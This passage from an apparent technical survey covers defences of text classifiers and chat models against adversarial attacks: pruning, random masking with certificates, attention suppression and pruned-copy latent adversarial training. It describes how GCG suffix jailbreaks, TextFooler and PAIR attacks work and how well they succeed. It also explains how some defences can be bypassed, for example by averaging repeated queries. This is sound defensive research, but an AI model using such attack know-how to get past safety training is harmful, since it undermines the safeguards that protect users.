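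A later method from an overlapping team makes the choice of mask less sensitive to small changes. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, start with a robust network and give every weight an importance score. The mask keeps the weights with the highest scores, so a tiny change in the scores can swap which weights survive. S2AP therefore trains the scores *s* to work well even under the worst small change *z*:

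$$\min_{s}\max_{z}\;L_{\text{adv}}\big(w\odot M(s+z)\big)$$

where *M* turns scores into a mask, and each layer has a limit on the size of *z*. On CIFAR-10 this usually raised accuracy under attack by 1 point or less.

Adversarial fine-tuning can repair a heavily pruned network, but it can be unnecessary or harmful when the pruned network is already robust. With HARP's original mask at 90% sparsity, ResNet18 scored 49.4% on CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning and 49.5% after it. For VGG16 at 99% sparsity, fine-tuning raised the score from 24.2% to 41.4%. On photographs of house numbers, however, it lowered ResNet18's score at 90% sparsity from 49.0% to 40.1%.

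### Which of these lessons hold for text

Zheng and colleagues pruned BERT, a transformer, under an adversarial loss three years before Piras and colleagues presented S2AP as the first adversarial pruning of a transformer, so that claim holds only for image transformers. Piras and colleagues, who describe language applications as "rather unexplored", tested S2AP on a small image transformer. HYDRA's accuracy under attack fell from 26.5% at 20% sparsity to 24.7% at 50%, and S2AP added a little over a point.

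Varying sparsity by layer is the lesson with the best direct test on text. EarlyRobust did far better on IMDB when it could remove different shares from different layers. The copying method removes the same share from every neuron in every layer, yet it still kept 53.2% on IMDB with half its weights gone. Adjusting the surviving weights may make the distribution less important, or the copying method might improve if it too could vary the share by layer.

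Evidence is mixed on whether removing single weights preserves more robustness than removing larger structures. In the image benchmark, removing single weights preserved more robustness than removing whole filters for most methods. In the BERT tests at 50% sparsity, the robust ticket, which removes single weights, beat EarlyRobust by 9 points on SST-2, but the two were within 2 points on AG News and IMDB.

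No comparable test on text isolates the effect of the order of pruning and robust training. Such a test would start from one pre-trained BERT, use the same adversarial training and total computation, and change only when the pruning happens. It would also need stronger attacks than the usual ones. When the image researchers replaced the attack from the original papers with AutoAttack, TwinRep's reported robustness at 90% sparsity fell from 49.3% to 42.9%. Nobody seems to have run a similar check on the pruned BERT models, so it is unclear how much of their reported robustness would remain under stronger attacks.

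## Pruning the input

Several defences remove part of the text, or part of the model's internal representation of it, without changing the model's weights. They rely on the fact that a substituted word can mislead the classifier only if the classifier processes it. If an attacker replaces "contrived" with "engineered" in a review, a classifier given only a random tenth of the review usually won't process the new word.

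### Voting over masked copies

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known example, RanMASK, in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*.

1. During training, the program hides a random share of the words in each text and fine-tunes the classifier on what remains. It puts a marker in place of each hidden word. BERT and RoBERTa already know this marker, because their pre-training consisted largely of guessing hidden words.
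2. At test time, it makes many copies of the incoming text, each with different words hidden.
3. It classifies every copy and returns the label with the most votes, or the one with the highest average score.

On AG News, RanMASK works best with 90% of the words hidden, so the classifier receives about four words of an average article at a time.

### The arithmetic of the certificate

RanMASK is a certified defence, which means it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, here the number of words replaced, can change the answer.

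Suppose a text has 20 words, each copy shows 2 of them, and an attacker has altered 2. A copy could show any of 190 pairs of words, and 153 of these pairs contain neither altered word. The chance that a random copy avoids both is therefore

$$\frac{\binom{18}{2}}{\binom{20}{2}}=\frac{153}{190}\approx 0.805$$

A copy that hides every changed word is identical to the copy of the original text with the same words hidden, so it gets the same vote. The attacker can influence only the 19.5% of votes that come from copies where a changed word is still visible. If a label had at least 90% of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least 70.5% and still wins.

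For a text of *h* words with *k* visible and *d* altered, the share of votes that the attacker can influence is

$$\Delta=1-\frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

and the certificate holds if the label's share of the votes, minus Δ, is above 50%. Showing more words makes each copy easier to classify but gives the attacker more influence, as the 20-word example shows:

| Words visible | Votes that two altered words can influence | Votes the label needs |
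|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.5% | more than 69.5% |
| 5 | 44.7% | more than 94.7% |
| 10 | 76.3% | no share is enough |

Longer texts have too many possible copies to classify. A 43-word article with four words visible, for example, has 123,410. Zeng and colleagues classify 5,000 random copies and cautiously estimate the share of all copies that would receive the label. If 90% of the sampled copies agree, the estimate is about 89%. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

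### How many words can RanMASK certify?

Zeng and colleagues report that, for more than half of the texts, no change to five words on AG News or two words on SST-2 can alter the classification. Both figures seem to be one too high. With 40% of the words hidden, each copy has a 60% chance of showing any given word, so a single altered word can influence 60% of the votes and no certificate is possible. Yet they report one certified word on AG News at this masking rate, and one on SST-2 with only 20% of the words hidden. The error probably comes from their pseudocode, which raises the number of altered words until the condition fails, then returns that number instead of the one before it. The corrected figures would be four words on AG News and one on SST-2.

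A later test fits this reading. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) re-ran RanMASK on AG News with 80% of the words hidden and certified two words, whereas the original paper reports three. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows a similar procedure, reports one certified word with only 10% hidden. That result looks impossible for the same reason.

The calculation is too generous in another way. An attack can take votes from the right label only on copies that already voted for it, so Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by the right label's share of the votes among the affected copies. They estimate that share using randomly chosen words, but an attacker chooses words that matter to the prediction. Suppose the right label has 65% of the votes in the 20-word example. On their estimate, it would lose 12.7 points and keep 52.3%. But if every copy that showed one of the altered words had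 voted for the right label, it could lose 19.5 points and keep 45.5%. Using Δ without multiplying it by this share avoids the problem.

The certificate covers misspelled and replaced words, but not inserted or deleted ones, because the proof matches the two texts position by position. A paraphrase usually changes far more words than the certificate allows. Even the standard attacks can exceed the limit, since they can change about 13 words in an average AG News article under the benchmark by Li and colleagues. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested RanMASK on AG News against MAYA, an attack that can rewrite phrases and sentences as well as words, and accuracy fell to 19.8%.

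### Deleting words instead of masking them

Huang and colleagues' defence, CERT-ED, deletes words without leaving a marker. If it happens to delete a word that an attacker inserted, the resulting text could also have come from the original. CERT-ED's guarantee can therefore cover any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

The program deletes each word independently with probability *p*. If an attacker makes *r* edits, the chance that random deletion removes every trace of them is at least *p<sup>r</sup>*. With *p* at 0.9 and five edits, this is 0.59, so the attacker can influence at most 41% of the votes. Suppose the leading label has 95% and the runner-up 5%. In the worst case, the leader falls to 54% and the runner-up rises to 46%. A sixth edit could reverse the result. The largest number of edits that the certificate covers is

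$$r=\left\lfloor \log_{p}\left(1-\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2}\right)\right\rfloor$$

where μ₁ is a cautious estimate of the leader's share and μ₂ of the runner-up's.

With RoBERTa as the classifier, the median certificate covered two edits on AG News, two on IMDB and eight on SatNews, a collection of satirical and genuine news articles that average 385 words. Two edits are about 5% of an AG News article but less than 1% of an IMDB review.

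The next table gives accuracy under attack with 90% of the words masked or deleted. DeepWordBug misspells words, BAE-I inserts them, and Clare can both substitute and insert them.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | Clare | BAE-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None | 94.5% | 22.1% | 29.0% | 43.5% | 29.5% | 58.5% |
| AG News | RanMASK | 91.7% | 48.5% | 45.1% | 47.7% | 77.3% | 79.6% |
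| AG News | CERT-ED | 92.0% | 56.1% | 54.4% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| IMDB | None | 94.8% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 30.0% | 50.3% | 28.1% |
| IMDB | RanMASK | 86.9% | 53.0% | 52.4% | 45.9% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| IMDB | CERT-ED | 87.9% | 54.0% | 55.3% | 49.9% | 82.3% | 71.1% |

CERT-ED did worse than RanMASK against the two attacks that insert words, although only CERT-ED's certificate covers insertions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to speed. They stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure, so a slow defence can look strong because the attack has time for fewer queries. CERT-ED is about three times as fast as RanMASK, so on AG News Clare averaged 8,891 queries against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK. On SatNews, every Clare attack on either defence ran out of time, so those scores don't measure robustness.

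### How much of the robustness is poor feedback?

In their own tests on AG News, Zeng and colleagues found that RanMASK kept 42.7% accuracy under TextFooler when it averaged the copies' scores and 55.1% when it counted votes. RoBERTa trained with FreeLB kept 24.6%. With BERT and only 5% of the words hidden, voting kept 68.6% and averaging 13.2%, a much wider gap. When so few words are hidden, almost all copies vote the same way, so TextFooler has the same problem it had with SAFER.

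*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that random masking resisted attacks best when the classifier used a single masked copy per query, and less well as it used more. Averaging several copies gives the attacker a less noisy score. The paper concludes that most of the robustness comes from obstructing the attack. This criticism applies to robustness measured with TextFooler and similar attacks, but not to a correctly calculated certificate, which holds however much the attacker knows.

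Zeng and colleagues ran the attacks on SST-2 and IMDB with only 30% of the words hidden, too few for any certificate. On SST-2, RanMASK with averaged scores had 8.9% accuracy under TextFooler, below FreeLB's 13.9%. Its accuracy rose to 23.4% when it used vote counting and was more likely to hide words that a language model rated as unlikely in context. On IMDB, RanMASK with averaged scores had 23.5% accuracy, compared with 3.5% for FreeLB. *RobustMask* (2025) later applied random masking to models that rank documents in search results.

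### Weakening attention to selected words

Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, leave the text intact and limit how much the model can draw on some of the words. They noticed that attacks move a model's attention towards words that have little to do with the task. When they gave a fine-tuned BERT the attention values from the original texts, it correctly classified 87% to 91% of the adversarial examples it had previously misclassified.

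A deployed model doesn't have the original text, so their defence suppresses whichever words get the most attention:

1. In each layer, add up the attention that each token receives across all heads.
2. Draw a random number between 10% and 20% of the text's length.
3. Set the attention paid to that many of the highest-ranked tokens to zero. (For some models the program reduces it instead.)
4. Draw a new number for the next layer, and new numbers every time the model runs.

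For a text of 36 tokens, this suppresses three to seven tokens in each layer. It needs no extra training. The table gives attack success rates for BERT-large on Amazon product reviews, so lower is better. The dropout rows show the effect of switching off a random 10% of neurons on each run.

| Defence | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 47.5% | 61.3% |
| Dynamic attention | 41.9% | 52.9% | 55.3% |
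| Adversarial training | 45.9% | 53.7% | 60.0% |
| Dynamic attention and adversarial training | 41.5% | 55.1% | 51.8% |
| Dropout | 35.8% | 45.2% | 45.1% |
| Dynamic attention and dropout | 43.9% | 50.9% | 50.5% |

Dynamic attention made the classifier easier to attack in two of three cases. Shen and colleagues explain that a randomised model is secure against an altered text only if it answers correctly in every random state, so it can resist fewer perturbations than the fixed model. Dynamic attention did make attacks slower, as TextFooler's queries rose from 379 to 651 per text. It worked much better for spam detection on the Enron emails, where TextFooler's success rate fell from 44.0% to 16.0%.

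The defence is more useful against stored examples. Of the texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, only 33.5% fooled the model with dynamic attention. When the attacker could submit each text ten times and needed only one success, the figure rose to 47.5%. With dropout instead of dynamic attention, it rose from 46.6% to 93.2%.

Shen and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, one of which accepted only altered texts on which attention was spread fairly evenly. Using TextFooler, this attack could produce examples for only 6.9% of texts, and about 55% of those examples also fooled the defended model. Neither attack averaged the defended model's scores over repeated runs.

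### Removing part of the representation

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, remove something less visible than words. Their method, PURE, works on the vectors that the model's last layer produces for the tokens of one text. It finds the direction *v*, of length 1, that accounts for the largest part of those vectors, called the first principal component, and subtracts it from each vector *x<sub>i</sub>*:

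$$x_i\leftarrow x_i-(x_i\cdot v)\,v$$

For example, if a text has two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the main direction is (1, 0). Subtracting each vector's component in that direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which removes what the tokens had in common and keeps the difference. PURE then combines the vectors using a form of self-attention with no trainable parameters and averages them for the classifier. Developers fine-tune the whole model as usual with this step in place, using no adversarial examples.

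The main direction differs from text to text, but the vectors for common words such as "the" tend to lie along it. Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers can easily target a few dominant directions, and that spreading the vectors more evenly makes the boundary between classes more stable.

With BERT on SST-2, PURE raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4%, while PGD reached 12.6% and FreeLB 10.8%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection task, PURE raised accuracy under TextFooler from 2.3% to 17.2%, though DNE, a defence based on synonyms, reached 22.0%. Training with PURE took 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and classifying a text took 1.1 times as long. Training with PGD took 3.3 times as long. Temperature scaling, which needs just as little compute, kept accuracy at 41.6% on SST-2 in Wang and Lin's similar benchmark.

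The ablations suggest that removing the component explains only part of the gain. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% with removal alone and 16.1% with only the new way of combining vectors, so most of the gain needed both. PURE finds the main direction with a fast randomised method. Replacing it with an exact calculation lowered accuracy under attack to 24.5% on SST-2 and 3.9% on MRPC. Wang and colleagues speculate that the randomness makes the model harder to attack. If so, averaging over repeated queries might weaken this defence too.

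PURE helped less with Qwen2.5, a newer model that generates text. On SST-2, removing one component raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2%. Removing five added little more and lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether PURE would help current chat models.

### When the removed word carries the meaning

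Removing part of the input can remove the evidence for the right answer. Zeng and colleagues describe a text whose only positive word is "love". If the program hides fewer than half of the words, most copies still show "love" and the vote should be correct. If it hides 90%, nine copies in ten contain only neutral words. This helps explain why, at that rate, RanMASK's clean accuracy fell to 49.6% on SST-2, no better than guessing, but was still 91.1% on AG News. A news article usually contains several words that reveal its topic.

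Losing a negation is worse, because the remaining words suggest the opposite meaning. In "I would not recommend this film", a copy that shows "recommend" but hides "not" looks like praise. If the sentence belongs to a 20-word review and each copy shows two words, only one in 19 of the copies that show "recommend" also shows "not". Huang and colleagues suggest that their method may have lost the most clean accuracy on IMDB because of sensitivity to single words such as "not". Dynamic attention carries a similar risk, since the words that receive the most attention in an ordinary text are often the ones that matter.

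A certificate can guarantee a wrong label, because it covers every text within a set number of edits, whatever those edits do to the meaning. Suppose the only verdict in a long review is "I would not recommend it", and CERT-ED certifies the review's label against two edits. Deleting "not" takes one edit, so the classifier must give the same label when the review says "I would recommend it", and one of the two labels must be wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change a text's meaning in some tasks, and sentiment classification is an obvious example.

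### Combining input pruning with the other defences

RanMASK, CERT-ED and PURE involve no adversarial training. RanMASK and CERT-ED train on texts with random words missing, and PURE trains on complete texts but removes one component from each representation. Shen and colleagues did add adversarial training to dynamic attention. Compared with undefended BERT, the combination made PWWS attacks succeed less often but TextBugger and TextFooler attacks succeed more often.

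None of these studies also permanently prunes the model. The closest test combines dynamic attention with dropout, which suppresses some words and some neurons on each run. Against live attacks on the Amazon reviews, the combination did worse than dropout alone in all three cases.

A robust ticket could still replace the full model in random masking, because the certificates are valid for any classifier that votes on the masked copies. A ticket with whole heads and neurons removed would also save time on each of the 1,000 copies that RanMASK uses for a single prediction. But both ticket methods use complete texts to choose which weights to keep, and those weights may not work well on a text with nine-tenths of its words masked. The search for the ticket would probably need to use masked texts as well.

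## Pruned copies of large models as a source of training attacks

In the defences described so far, any pruned model is also the one deployed. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) instead prune a copy of a large model, build training attacks on the copy, and then discard it. This reduces the computation needed for training but not the size of the deployed model, which keeps all its weights.

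### Why building attacks costs so much

Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout training, because the model learns to resist the old ones. For large models, a common attack is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which appends a short suffix of tokens to the input. In each round, it uses the gradient to list promising replacements for single tokens, tests a sample of them, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. GCG has to search because tokens are discrete, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token suffixes.

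*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares how many passes through the model two defences need to generate one adversarial example. R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, needed 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. CAT, the method the paper introduces, perturbs the embeddings with PGD and needed 10 of each. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT. R2D2's batches were four times as large, so CAT was about 120 times faster per example.

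Training on embeddings also protected chat models against attacks made of real text. In a test of only 40 requests, PAIR, a program that rewrites prompts, succeeded against the Zephyr model on 10% of requests after CAT and 40% after R2D2.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's internal representations instead of its embeddings. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into its earlier layers *f* and its later layers *g*, and add the perturbation between them:

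$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

They do not expect a real attacker to reach these representations. They reason that deeper layers represent more abstract features of a text, so one small perturbation there may imitate many different attacks on the wording. Some perturbed states correspond to no possible text, which may help the model resist attacks that its developers did not foresee.

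Latent training had only a small advantage over perturbing embeddings in text classification. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to detect descriptions of injuries and measured the trade-off between its performance on clean text and on adversarial text written by people. Latent training improved that trade-off by 1.1% more than embedding perturbations did.

Results on chat models were stronger. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed four layers at once to make a particular harmful answer more likely, then trained the model to refuse anyway. GCG succeeded on 19.7% of requests to the original Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, 3.9% after ordinary refusal training, and 0.9% after training with latent and embedding perturbations. On Llama 2, this training took 9 times as many passes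 as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many.

Even so, most of the computation goes into the attack. He and colleagues estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in latent training. Other recent work uses similar numbers of steps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 16 attack steps for every four weight updates, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses eight for every two.

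### Moving the attack to a pruned copy

He and colleagues start from a model that they have already fine-tuned as a classifier:

1. Score every neuron in the feed-forward parts of the model (also called MLP blocks), and remove the lowest-scoring 25% from a copy.
2. For each batch of texts, run eight PGD steps on the copy to find a harmful perturbation of one layer's representations.
3. Add that perturbation to the same layer of the full model and compute the loss there, along with the loss on the unaltered texts.
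4. Update a small correction module in the full model, leaving all its original weights frozen.

A perturbation built on the pruned copy can be applied to the full model because the removed neurons lie inside the feed-forward blocks, so the vectors passed between layers have the same length in both models.

The pruning score, ActGrad, is the product of activation and gradient that Molchanov and colleagues derived for image networks. For neuron *j* in layer *l*, the program adds up its absolute value over every token *t* of a small sample of training texts:

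$$s_{l,j}=\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t\left|a^{(l)}_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a^{(l)}_{t,j}}\right|$$

It then prunes globally, as EarlyRobust does.

### The argument for ActGrad

The copy doesn't have to classify texts well. It only has to give PGD a gradient that points in roughly the same direction as the full model's. Each neuron contributes to that gradient, and pruning a neuron removes its contribution. Let *S* be the neurons that the copy keeps, and let *r<sub>j</sub>* be the gradient at neuron *j*. The activation-times-gradient mass that the copy leaves out is

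$$M(S)=\sqrt{\sum_{j\notin S}(a_j r_j)^2}$$

He and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, using the copy weakens the attack by at most a constant times the sum, over the PGD steps, of the step size times this mass, plus a small remainder.

For example, suppose a layer has four neurons whose products are 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Removing one of the weakest leaves out a mass of 0.1, while removing the strongest leaves out 0.8. Removing a neuron at random leaves out a quarter of the squared mass on average, which corresponds to a mass of about 0.48.

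The theorem does not fully cover ActGrad. Its mass comes from perturbed representations, but ActGrad scores neurons on unaltered texts, and an attack can change which neurons matter. The proof also assumes that no removed neuron has an activation close to zero. A neuron with an activation of 0.01 and a gradient of 5 has a product of only 0.05, so ActGrad would probably remove it, and the copy would lose that large gradient. The bound becomes very loose in such cases. The theorem gives a reason to try ActGrad, but experiments have to show whether it works.

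### The low-rank correction

The only part of the full model that learns is a representation fine-tuning module, or ReFT. It changes a token's vector *h* at one layer:

$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{T}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

*R* selects a small number of directions, 64 in the main experiments. *Rh* is the vector's current position along those directions, and *Wh* + *b* is the position the module has learned to replace it with. The rest of the vector stays the same.

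In a simplified case, *h* has two numbers and an attack has changed it from (1, 5) to (3, 5). If *R* is (1, 0), the module can alter only the first number. If it has learned *W* = (0, 0.2) and *b* = 0, it predicts the first number from the second, gets 0.2 × 5 = 1, and restores the vector to (1, 5). If the attack had changed the second number instead, the module could not have corrected it, and its prediction of the first number would also have been wrong.

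On Llama-3.1-8B, the module uses 64 directions and has about half a million trainable parameters, or 0.0066% of the model. That seems close to the minimum, because GCG succeeded on 94% of film reviews with 4 directions, 87% with 16, 56% with 32 and 15% with 64. He and colleagues report no higher setting, so more directions might improve robustness further.

The module also has to correct more than the last token, even though these classifiers base their prediction on that token. In later layers, the last token attends to earlier ones, so any altered token left uncorrected can affect it again. On Pythia-1.4B, correcting the last 20 tokens instead of only the last one reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%. Applying the correction in a late layer worked much worse than in an early or middle one.

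### Results on three models

The experiments by He and colleagues follow the set-up of Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), who also turned text-generating models into classifiers and attacked them with suffixes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Pythia-1.4B, whose names give their approximate size in billions of parameters. They included two attacks that add ten tokens to the end of a text. GCG, a white-box attack, ran for ten rounds. The other attack tries up to 500 random suffixes.

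The table gives results on IMDB reviews. The attack columns show success rates, so lower is better. Computation is in trillions of operations per training step.

| Model | Defence | Clean accuracy | Random suffixes | GCG | Share of weights trained | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 98% | 93% | 97% | – | – |
| Llama | R2D2 | 100% | 8% | 58% | 100% | 3,750.4 |
| Llama | Full latent training | 95% | 0% | 2% | 100% | 167.0 |
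| Llama | CAT | 98% | 1% | 8% | 0.56% | 184.5 |
| Llama | **Pruned copy** | 98% | 5% | 15% | 0.0066% | 139.8 |
| Qwen | None | 100% | 98% | 99% | – | – |
| Qwen | R2D2 | 96% | 7% | 35% | 100% | 331.2 |
| Qwen | Full latent training | 95% | 6% | 10% | 100% | 66.4 |
| Qwen | CAT | 97% | 3% | 35% | 0.96% | 75.9 |
| Qwen | **Pruned copy** | 98% | 38% | 26% | 0.0085% | 39.2 |
| Pythia | None | 97% | 73% | 97% | – | – |
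| Pythia | R2D2 | 100% | 5% | 19% | 100% | 161.7 |
| Pythia | Full latent training | 96% | 1% | 14% | 100% | 28.6 |
| Pythia | CAT | 98% | 4% | 19% | 0.95% | 32.2 |
| Pythia | **Pruned copy** | 94% | 14% | 33% | 0.0203% | 19.6 |

On Llama, the method reduced GCG's success rate from 97% to 15%, a large gain for so few trained weights. Full latent training reduced it to 2% and was more robust under both attacks on all three models, but it takes more compute than using the pruned copy.

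The weakest result is on Qwen, where random suffixes succeeded on 38% of reviews, compared with 6% after full latent training. He and colleagues suggest that random suffixes exploit the model's tendency to label negative reviews positive, which GCG did not fully expose. Random suffixes did better than ten rounds of GCG, which also suggests that GCG fell well short of finding the most damaging suffixes.

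A more persistent attacker would probably do better on the other models too. Howe and colleagues ran GCG for up to 128 rounds and found that its success rose steadily with computation, even against adversarially trained models. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained an advantage. They used GCG attacks for training, though, and note that training on latent attacks, which require less computation, might help the defender more.

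He and colleagues ran each attack on only 100 texts, so a success rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 7 points. R2D2's scores may also be too favourable because, according to the paper, its training attacks came from the same 100 texts as the final test.

On two other tasks, both with Pythia, the pruned-copy method defended better than R2D2 on one and worse on the other. On the Enron spam emails, GCG succeeded on 8% of texts with the pruned-copy method, 11% with R2D2 and 29% with full latent training. On PasswordMatch, which asks whether two strings are identical, it succeeded on 52%, 4% and 88% respectively. PasswordMatch inputs have only 12 to 20 tokens, so a ten-token suffix is a very large change, and latent perturbations seem to be a poor substitute for real suffixes here.

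### How much to prune, and which neurons

The next table shows GCG's success against Pythia on IMDB after training with copies pruned by different amounts.

| Neurons removed from the copy | GCG success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 75% | 95% |

Removing a quarter of the neurons from the copy lowered robustness by 7 points, which is within sampling error. Removing half made the training almost useless, leaving GCG's success rate close to the 97% it reached without any defence. A heavily pruned copy probably produces perturbations that have little effect on the full model, so the full model learns little from them.

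On the Enron emails, pruning a quarter of the copy's neurons cut GCG's success rate from 26% to 8%, but pruning half raised it to 76%. He et al. suggest that moderate pruning may remove noisy neurons and give a cleaner direction for the attack. The drop to 8% is too large to be sampling error in the test texts, but the paper does not report repeated training runs.

As with robust tickets, the choice of neurons matters as well as the number. At 25% pruning on IMDB, GCG succeeded on 33% of texts when ActGrad chose the neurons and 95% when they were chosen at random. It succeeded on 97% under a third rule, which kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative reviews. ActGrad kept more neurons in the early and middle layers than this rule did.

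### How much computation the copy saves

Compared with full latent training, the method reduced estimated computation per step by 16% on Llama, 41% on Qwen and 31% on Pythia, an average of 29.6%. Only part of this reduction comes from pruning. The rest comes from training a small correction, so the program doesn't have to calculate updates for the full model's weights. On Pythia, He and colleagues estimate that removing a quarter of the neurons cut total computation by about 20% compared with using an unpruned copy.

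The Llama figure of about 140 trillion operations is puzzling. The paper says that its main experiments prune 25% of the neurons, which would give about 118 trillion by its own formula. The formula gives 140 trillion only if nothing is pruned. The table may leave out the saving from pruning, in which case the average reduction would be about 34%. But if the Llama run used an unpruned copy, its 15% attack success rate is not evidence that pruned copies work on a model of that size.

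Measured savings also differ from the estimates. Time per step fell by 31.8% on Pythia but only 12.7% on Qwen, where fixed overhead, such as moving data in memory, took up more of the time. Peak memory fell much further, from 56.4 to 14.8 gigabytes on Qwen.

Using fewer attack steps would be a simpler way to save computation. By the paper's formula, four PGD steps instead of eight would reduce the computation for full latent training on Llama by 34%, without a pruned copy. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a single step on embeddings gave robustness comparable to ten steps, with a slightly larger loss of usefulness. He and colleagues do not compare their method with latent training that uses fewer steps, so it is unclear whether pruning the copy is the best way to save that much computation.

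### Models that generate text

All these results concern classifiers. He and colleagues expect the savings to carry over to chat models, because neither the attack nor the update depends on the model having a classification layer. They leave open whether the robustness would carry over too. It may be harder to achieve, since a latent attack on a chat model has to make a whole harmful answer more likely, whereas an attack on these classifiers only has to flip a binary label. The gradient from a copy with a quarter of its neurons pruned might be good enough for flipping a label but not for producing a harmful answer.

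A limited search of work since June 2025 found no method that combines pruning with adversarial training in text-generating models. The closest work prunes chat models directly, as Si and colleagues did. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) likewise reports that pruning reduced harmful answers under five further types of jailbreak, including optimised suffixes and translated requests.

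The missing experiment would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could repeat Sheshadri and colleagues' training on Llama 3, build the perturbations on a pruned copy, and compare the result with ordinary latent training with the same compute.

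## The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training takes extra computation, and it may also make a model worse on ordinary inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that for some problems no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, however much training data it has. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this trade-off may explain why their robust tickets lost some clean accuracy on film reviews, though the published figures give only limited support for this.

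### A problem that forces a choice

The proof uses an artificial problem with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features are random numbers with variance 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero. For example, there could be 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.3 when the label is +1 and −0.3 when it is −1.

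Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. When the label is +1, the average has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.6. The attacker can then move the mean of the average from 0.3 to −0.3, and the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The same shift can reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.4 but can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

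Combining the two kinds of feature more cleverly does not avoid the problem. If the strong feature is right with probability *p* and a classifier makes a share δ of errors on clean inputs, then

$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When *p* is 0.95, the limit on accuracy under attack is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

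The limit exists because some attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs with the other label. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak features are right. An attack on any of the other 95% makes the weak features contradict the strong one in the same way, but in these inputs the strong feature is right. The classifier has to treat both cases alike. If it misclassifies only 1% of clean inputs, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts, which limits its accuracy under attack to a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

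Removing features can also produce a robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using only the features most closely related to the label. These classifiers were robust without adversarial training. Adding weaker features raised their clean accuracy and lowered their robustness. A robust ticket may work similarly, with weights removed instead of features.

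### Where text differs

A film review also contains many words that are weakly correlated with one label. Ordinary training teaches the model to use them all, because each helps a little on ordinary text. PGD on embeddings resembles the attack in the proof, since it shifts thousands of embedding values by small amounts.

TextFooler, however, makes large changes to a few words. In the artificial problem, shifting only 10 of the 100 weak features by 0.6 leaves the average of all 100 with a mean of 0.24 and accuracy at 99.2%. To do the original damage through ten features, the attacker would have to shift each by 6, and an attacker who can do that can also flip the strong feature. Similarly, an attacker on text can replace "contrived" as easily as any weaker word. Relying on one strong word is then unsafe, and using many cues might be better for both accuracy and robustness.

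The proof also assumes that an attack never changes the correct label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a finding that 56.5% of the sentences altered by TextGrad, a word-substitution attack, changed in meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives the difficulty of preserving meaning as its reason for focusing on character-level attacks. A model trained to ignore changes that alter the correct label may lose clean accuracy simply because some of its training labels are wrong.

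### What the tickets lost

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from ordinary fine-tuning in the same paper. "Attacked" means accuracy under TextFooler. The figures for EarlyRobust and for PGD training of the unpruned model come from Xi and colleagues.

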